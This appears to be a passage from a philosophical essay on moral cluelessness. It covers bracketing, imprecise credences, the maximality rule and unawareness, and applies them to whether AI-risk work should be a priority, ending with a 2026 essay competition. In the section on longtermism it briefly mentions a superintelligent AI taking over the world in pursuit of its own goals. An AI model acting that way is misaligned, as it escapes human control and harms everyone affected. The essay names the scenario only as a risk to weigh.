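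(Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3 instead of 0.2. With that figure the bednets are never better for the future than the wish, so by their own definition the donor isn't clueless about it.)

The simplest version, which they call bottom-up bracketing, removes one person at a time. It goes wrong in the following case, where three people are affected and the agent has no idea how likely rain is:

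| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 (total 11) | 1, 0, 10 (total 11) |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 (total 20) | 0, 20, 0 (total 20) |

Option B does more good in either kind of weather, but the agent cannot tell which option is better for the second person or for the third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves both people out of the comparison and selects A because of the first person's single unit.

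Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, in which the agent looks for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. The agent ranks one option above another if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one. In the rain case, the largest such group contains all three people, so B ranks higher. In the donation case, it contains the two children, so the bednets rank higher.

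Even this version can rank three options in a circle, because different people drop out of different comparisons. Take two people and three new options, again with an unknown chance of rain:

| | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 2 | 2, 10 |
| Y | 1, 20 | 1, 2 |
| Z | 0, 10 | 0, 20 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z, since in both comparisons only the first person's interests are clear. But Z beats X, because it is much better for the second person in either weather. Critics argue that such rankings lead agents to give up value for nothing. Suppose someone who holds X can swap it now for a slightly worse version of X, or wait for a chance to take Y and then Z. Reasoning backwards, this person would swap X for Z at the end, and so would take Y before that, because Y beats Z. The slightly worse X beats Y, so they accept it now, even though they could have kept X.

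Kollin and colleagues avoid this by comparing whole plans. They first discard any plan that the agent would have a reason to abandon under ordinary consequentialism with the same imprecise credences. This rules out accepting X, because waiting for Z is clearly better. Two plans remain, one ending in Y and one in Z, and bracketing selects the one ending in Y. They concede that their rule may not always recommend gathering information that would change what the agent sets aside, even when gathering it seems required. This is a significant weakness, because further research is often the most sensible response to cluelessness.

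Another problem, much like that of the coloured book covers for the principle of indifference, is that the result can depend on how one divides up those affected. Suppose the donor treats the child at risk of malaria and future generations as one group. Bednets are then worth between −60 and 30 to this group and the wish is worth 5, so the comparison is unclear and the group drops out. Only the child who wants a wish remains, so granting the wish comes out better. Kollin and colleagues want a finer division, into short episodes of people's lives or small regions of space and time. Dividing by individual people would be more natural, but different acts lead to different people being born, so there may be nobody to compare across the options.

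Bracketing nevertheless withstands Yim's argument better than the other restricted views, because it does not need to distinguish simple cases from complex ones. If the helper is clueless about how helping will affect the people at the far end of the chain, bracketing leaves those people out of the assessment, and the benefit to the old lady can still determine whether to help.

### Verdicts that depend on what the agent investigates

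What an agent can foresee depends partly on what the agent investigates. Christopher Jay based an objection on this in *Utilitas* in 2020. An agent who has time to investigate only one of two questions could foresee either answer, but not both.

A donor with one free evening could read about either insecticide resistance or local health services. Reading about resistance would give the donor overall reason to keep the money, while reading about health services would give overall reason to donate it. If only what the donor actually learns counts, whether donating is permissible depends on which topic the donor happened to pick. If what the donor could have learned counts, there seems to be no fact about which of the two effects is foreseeable. Jay concludes that theories that count only foreseeable consequences give verdicts that are either arbitrary or indeterminate. The objection also applies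 to Greaves, who has to separate foreseeable effects from unforeseeable ones before applying the principle of indifference.

Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, accepts that verdicts can vary in this way but considers it harmless. The variation comes from what may be the best strategy for agents with limited time and mental capacity. Similarly, a doctor who has time for only one of two tests can reasonably treat the patient according to its result, even if the other test would have pointed to a different treatment.

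A donor who wanted to keep the money might deliberately read about the topic more likely to supply an excuse. But choosing a topic is an act with an expected value, so a consequentialist can criticise the donor for choosing badly. Forschler's reply therefore seems right for ordinary choices. Yim's argument does imply that the variation is more common, because many causal chains lead from any act and which ones come to mind is partly accidental.

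### Counting every consequence

Chappell replies that unknown effects give the agent no competing reason, but he does not exclude any consequences from counting. Because unknown effects still matter on his view, it also explains the value of research better than a theory that never counts them.

This reply works less well once someone has described one of Yim's chains, because the agent then has competing reasons. A commenter on Chappell's essay made the same point about saving a child, which affects farmed animals, wild animals, economic growth and the climate, perhaps some for better and others for worse. Someone in the discussion suggested treating these effects like any other facts that are hard to discover, and acting on one's best overall estimate. The commenter replied that no single set of probabilities can be justified over all its rivals. Anyone who settles on precise probabilities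 should also be surprised if the direct benefit to the child still decides the matter, given how much else is at stake.

Slater's suggestion that consequentialists accept widespread ignorance of right and wrong does not depend on any estimate. Dorsey (2012) defends a related position in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, arguing that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism troubles metaphysical realists. Metaphysical realists believe that the world exists independently of what anyone thinks about it, and they don't give up this belief when a sceptic argues that nobody can know what the world is like. The comparison is imperfect, because most realists think the sceptic is wrong about how little we know, whereas a consequentialist who follows Slater's suggestion agrees with Lenman about how little we know.

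Slater also points out that the objection does not apply to "closed scenarios", cases whose description rules out massive remote effects. Suppose the last two people alive are on a planet that will be destroyed in an hour, and one of them can relieve the other's pain. Neither will have descendants whom the act could affect, so a consequentialist can know that relieving the pain is right. Slater doubts that many people will be satisfied with either response, but thinks their dissatisfaction may show what they demand of a moral theory. If they want guidance for everyday decisions, closed scenarios will not provide it, because everyday decisions are not closed.

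## What the dispute means for putting AI risk first

Yim does not mention AI in the abstract or in the argument about the old lady's grandchildren. The connection comes through Greaves, who also defends longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very greatly, in deciding what to do now. Many longtermists prioritize reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, which is hard to justify if they cannot tell whether their efforts do more good than harm. In *A list of resources on Cluelessness*, Buhler (2025) lists Yim's note among works that give reasons to think we are clueless about how to increase welfare impartially.

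### The longtermist case

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The case for strong longtermism* that, in the most important decisions people now face, the options that are nearly the best overall are also nearly the best for the far future, and do most of their good there. A later version appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad.

The 2021 version uses bednets as its benchmark. They save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. The far future may contain vastly more people than anyone could help today. The main estimate is an expected 10^24 future lives, which allows for space settlement and conscious digital minds. A much more cautious estimate, which allows for neither, is 10^14.

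Greaves and MacAskill discuss two ways in which artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain, could do lasting harm. The AI might take over the world in pursuit of its own goals, or an authoritarian government might build it first and use it to make its rule permanent. Either outcome could last as long as civilisation does. They estimate the value of preventing such outcomes as follows:

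1. The chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction over the coming century is at least 0.1%.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent the catastrophe in at least 1% of the cases where it would otherwise happen.
3. The $1 billion therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, and each $100 lowers it by one in a trillion.
4. So each $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives on the main estimate, or 100 lives on the cautious one.

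Even the cautious figure is 4,000 times what bednets achieve. The first premise has some support from a survey of 352 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk was 5%. The second rests only on Greaves and MacAskill's judgment, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how effective AI safety work is. They also say their argument depends on how little funding the field had when they wrote.

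The case for putting AI risk first has one advantage over the case for other efforts to prevent extinction, because it doesn't depend entirely on the view that it is bad if people are never born. In many AI takeover scenarios, the future still contains a huge population, perhaps mostly of AIs whose welfare matters morally. Making their lives better is valuable even to someone who rejects that view.

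### How Greaves and MacAskill answer cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill accept that the unforeseeable effects of trivial choices, such as whether an unusually good person is born centuries from now, plausibly cancel in expectation. Their case for AI work relies instead on the effect the donor intends, which is to make AI safer. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the donation is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

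They also consider whether imprecise credences would undermine their conclusion. Suppose someone accepts the 10^14 estimate, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at only 0.001%, and thinks $1 billion would remove only 0.001% of that risk. AI work then saves the equivalent of 0.001 lives per $100, less than bednets do. They doubt that any reasonable agent's set of probability functions includes one this pessimistic, but they are less sure of this than they are that nobody should have such credences precisely.

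But 0.001 lives is still a benefit, and the more serious worry is that AI work does harm. If $1 billion of spending raised the probability of catastrophe by one in 100 million, every $100 spent would lose 0.1 lives even on the cautious estimate, four times as many as the same amount spent on bednets saves. To answer the objection from imprecision, Greaves and MacAskill therefore need to rule out small harmful effects as well as small beneficial ones.

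### Why AI work might backfire

Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the bracketing proposal, gives an example in comments that Aldred and Tremlett (2026) published in *Results* after an essay competition on cluelessness. Someone could either keep working for a relatively responsible AI lab or leave and campaign for a pause in AI development. Staying could be the best option or a terrible one, depending on which reasonable probabilities they use.

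A careful employee at an AI lab may make its systems safer but may also help it build more powerful systems sooner. A pause would give safety researchers more time, but if an authoritarian government ignored it, that government might be the first to develop superintelligence. So a measure that makes the first of Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios less likely could make the second more likely. An international agreement might avoid this, and Greaves and MacAskill support work on cooperation between countries, but a campaigner cannot be sure of getting one. The considerations on each side draw on different evidence, as in Greaves's complex cases.

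Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, examines what such an agent should do under the maximality rule, the permissive rule for imprecise credences that Greaves criticised. Suppose an AI project changes the chance of a good future by between −1 and +3 in a million, depending on the credence function. With 10^14 lives at stake, the project is worth between −100 million and +300 million lives. The rule permits both acting and abstaining, since neither is better on every function. Doubling the size of the project does not change this if it doubles both ends of the range. The agent needs evidence that raises the lower end above zero.

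Mogensen doubts that such evidence is available for projects aimed at the far future. Nobody can wait thousands of years to see whether they worked, and intuitive guesses have a poor record in fields where people can check them. He therefore expects that the maximality rule would not require impartial donors to choose these projects, though it could still permit them. His argument is thus a stronger objection to the claim that AI work should come first than to AI work itself.

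The rule has a well-known flaw, which Mogensen illustrates with an example from Adam Elga. One bet pays $15 if a certain claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and a second bet does the reverse. If the agent's credence in the claim ranges from below 0.4 to above 0.6, neither bet is favourable on every function, so the rule lets the agent decline both, even though taking both guarantees a $5 profit. A donor might likewise turn down two AI projects, each of which does well in exactly the cases where the other fails. Mogensen claims only that the rule is too plausible to exclude. He is inclined to believe the usual rankings of causes, but does not know of a decision theory that supports them without understating our uncertainty.

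### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Mogensen's examples involve consequences that people have already considered. Anthony DiGiovanni's 2025 series *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* is also about unawareness, meaning possible outcomes that the agent has not conceived of, or has conceived of only vaguely. "AI goes well", for instance, covers countless futures that differ enormously in value. PhilEvents' *CFP*, the call for entries to the 2026 competition, summarises DiGiovanni's view as being that our evidence about long-run consequences is too coarse for us to compare them. In more detail, the argument is:

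1. To be justified in preferring one act because of its total consequences, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, who could weigh every possible consequence, would give it the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the possible consequences is coarse enough, we have no such reason in favour of either act.
3. Our understanding of the consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.
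4. So we are never justified in preferring one act to another on these grounds.

Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar worry. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without considering the benefits of an industrial revolution. We may be in the same position. Greaves and MacAskill reply that an agent can add a "catchall" for all the possibilities not yet thought of, and then maximise expected value as usual.

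This lets the agent write down the calculation, but the catchall still needs a value. If the known effects of an AI project are worth +2 and the unknown ones anywhere from −5 to +5, the total runs from −3 to +7. DiGiovanni denies that we can solve this problem by assuming the unknown effects cancel and setting them at zero. People have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their earlier judgments, and these discoveries give us some information about what we might be missing, though it points in different directions. Yim's objection to Greaves is similar, since Yim also denies that the possibilities come in matching pairs.

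### What changes if Yim is right

If nearly every act is a complex case, cluelessness is no special reason to avoid AI work, and a donor cannot escape it by choosing a charity with more immediate benefits. A participant in the Forum discussion *Cluelessness Critiques Week* proposed giving 10% of one's income to GiveDirectly, which sends cash to people in extreme poverty, instead of taking a nice holiday. The participant argued that surely we know enough to say which does more good. Someone else replied that donations to poor countries might increase the suffering of farmed animals, or raise the risk from AI through population growth, much as in MichaelA's story about the old lady.

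The first participant thought no plausible probabilities would make these effects decisive. But with 10^14 future lives at stake, an increase of one in 100 trillion in the chance of extinction is enough to cancel the benefit of saving one life. With 10^24, an increase of one in a trillion trillion is enough. A donor can hardly be confident that any sizeable donation has a smaller effect than that. A donor can avoid the problem by rejecting such large numbers, but those numbers are also why $100 spent on AI safety looks so valuable.

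AI work may even have an advantage here. A poverty charity affects extinction risk only as a by-product, whereas AI safety researchers are trying to reduce it. If people who try to reduce a risk succeed somewhat more often than they make it worse, the range of expected values for AI work should extend further above zero than below it, though the range could still include negative values.

On the other hand, fewer other reasons support AI work if impartial consequentialism gives no guidance. In the same discussion, DiGiovanni accepted that we should prefer helping people to killing them, all things considered, because other moral reasons remain when we are clueless about total consequences. But DiGiovanni thought it much easier to deny that we should try to prevent AI misalignment rather than study an obscure branch of academic philosophy, unless the expected consequences favour the AI work.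 Ordinary morality gives us far fewer reasons to choose one research career over another than to be kind to an old lady.

A participant asked DiGiovanni whether any of DiGiovanni's own acts, even one as simple as not kicking a puppy, had been justifiably preferable to the alternatives in terms of total expected consequences. DiGiovanni thought not, and cited a paper arguing that "simple cluelessness" is fake, which is probably Yim's note. A critic of consequentialism could go further and conclude that a theory that can justify so few everyday choices is not much use as a guide to life.

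Defenders can reply that this argument proves too much. One participant compared killing the 100 people doing most to reduce our uncertainty about how to compare acts with giving them $10 million that would otherwise pay for torture. If an argument implies that we cannot tell which act has better expected consequences, we can reasonably suspect one of its premises. Richard Chappell compares this sort of cluelessness to radical scepticism.

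The reply is persuasive about torture but much less so about AI. Another participant asked whether someone who is sure that a good donation is better than torture should also be sure that aligning AI is better than leaving it misaligned. Even if so, that would not settle whether to stay at the lab or campaign for a pause, because people disagree about which makes alignment more likely.

It is also hard to fall back on other moral reasons. In *Announcing Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, one of the judges points out that any plausible moral view seems to need some limited form of consequentialism, since other things being equal we should save two drowning children instead of one. A view that includes this judgment also has to explain why the remote effects of saving the children don't make the comparison unclear.

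### Would a foreseeability rule help?

A rule that counted only the consequences an agent can confidently predict would protect the judgment about the drowning children, but it would also remove most of the case for AI work. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a funder who spends $1 billion can be 99.999% confident that the money will not affect whether a catastrophe happens. The risk of catastrophe may be fairly high, but any one funder would change it very little, and the same is true of asteroids and pandemics. The rule would therefore count the children saved by bednets but not the catastrophe that the AI funder might prevent.

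Greaves's wider sense of "foreseeable" again includes unlikely catastrophes. But a longtermist who adopts it still has to show clear overall reason to think that AI work makes these catastrophes less likely, and Mogensen and DiGiovanni question whether there is such reason.

### The 2026 competition

EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) ran from 17 to 23 August, with essays that challenged DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred and Tremlett report 76 entries. The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, did not award a special prize of up to $50,000, and none of them had significantly changed their minds. This outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging critiques of an argument DiGiovanni had made, and all three judges had worked on problems of this kind.

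Elliott Thornley won first place by arguing that even an agent with imprecise credences can justifiably prefer some acts to others. The following invented example shows how this could work. The agent's set contains two probability functions, and the numbers are expected values:

| Option | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the AI lab | 10 | 0 |
| Campaign for a pause | 0 | 10 |
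| Donate to Make-A-Wish | 4 | 4 |

Neither the lab nor the campaign beats the donation on both functions, so maximality permits the donation if these are the only choices. But the agent could also toss a coin between the lab and the campaign. The coin toss has an expected value of 5 on both functions, which is better than the donation on each. This contradicts the claim that no preference is ever justified, and it lets the agent reject options that are not the best on any function.

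Clifton thought this a neat argument but doubted that people could identify such options in practice, or that they must be willing to randomise. Clifton also thinks that being best on one function is very weak support for an act that may be terrible on another. In the table, the agent still has no reason to prefer either the lab or the campaign to the other.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, objected that maximality lets one outlying probability function override all the others, and suggested comparing acts by degree. One way is to divide the difference between the midpoints of their ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths. The AI project's range of −1 to +3 has a midpoint of 1 and a half-width of 2. Abstaining has a value of zero, so acting is better to degree 0.5, which fits the intuition that the project is a reasonable gamble.

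However, the result depends heavily on where the range ends. If the agent adds a function on which the project changes the chance of a good future by −5 in a million, the midpoint becomes −1 and the score falls to −0.25, which favours abstaining. Clifton raised the related concern that the boundaries of our credences are too fuzzy for us to say even to what degree one act is better. The other second-placed essay defended bottom-up bracketing. After reading it, DiGiovanni found the view more plausible but doubted that it would give much practical guidance, because bednet donations seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

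Other entrants argued that good forecasters beat chance on complicated geopolitical questions despite their incomplete models, so best guesses about the long term should count for something too. DiGiovanni replied that a comparison becomes arbitrary when it depends on how one fills in details that the evidence leaves open, and that this problem is far greater for comparisons of all an act's consequences than for predictions about next year's politics. This seems right about the far future as a whole, but someone might still show that a particular AI project is less exposed to the problem than most.

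Another objection, a pragmatic one, is that clueless people may as well act as if they weren't, since cluelessness doesn't favour any alternative. DiGiovanni answers that cluelessness can make a difference, because an agent who loses confidence in the impartial case may have other moral reasons to do something else. This answer is strongest when AI work conflicts with those reasons, for example when a job at a lab would require dishonesty, and weakest when the work is otherwise unobjectionable.

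Greaves and MacAskill recommend that people who are unsure what to fund consider paying for research or saving the money until they know more. *The Learning Trap*, another entry, uses simulations to argue for learning. They compare a precise Bayesian agent with two imprecise ones. When the imprecise agents cannot compare their options, one keeps to the status quo and the other picks freely among them. A critic replied that exploring unfamiliar options helps only if there is enough time to use what one learns, and that nobody knows how much time there is. Exploration can also do harm. Research into a danger from AI might speed up the technology, so a funder who pays for research instead of direct action still has to ask whether the research could backfire.
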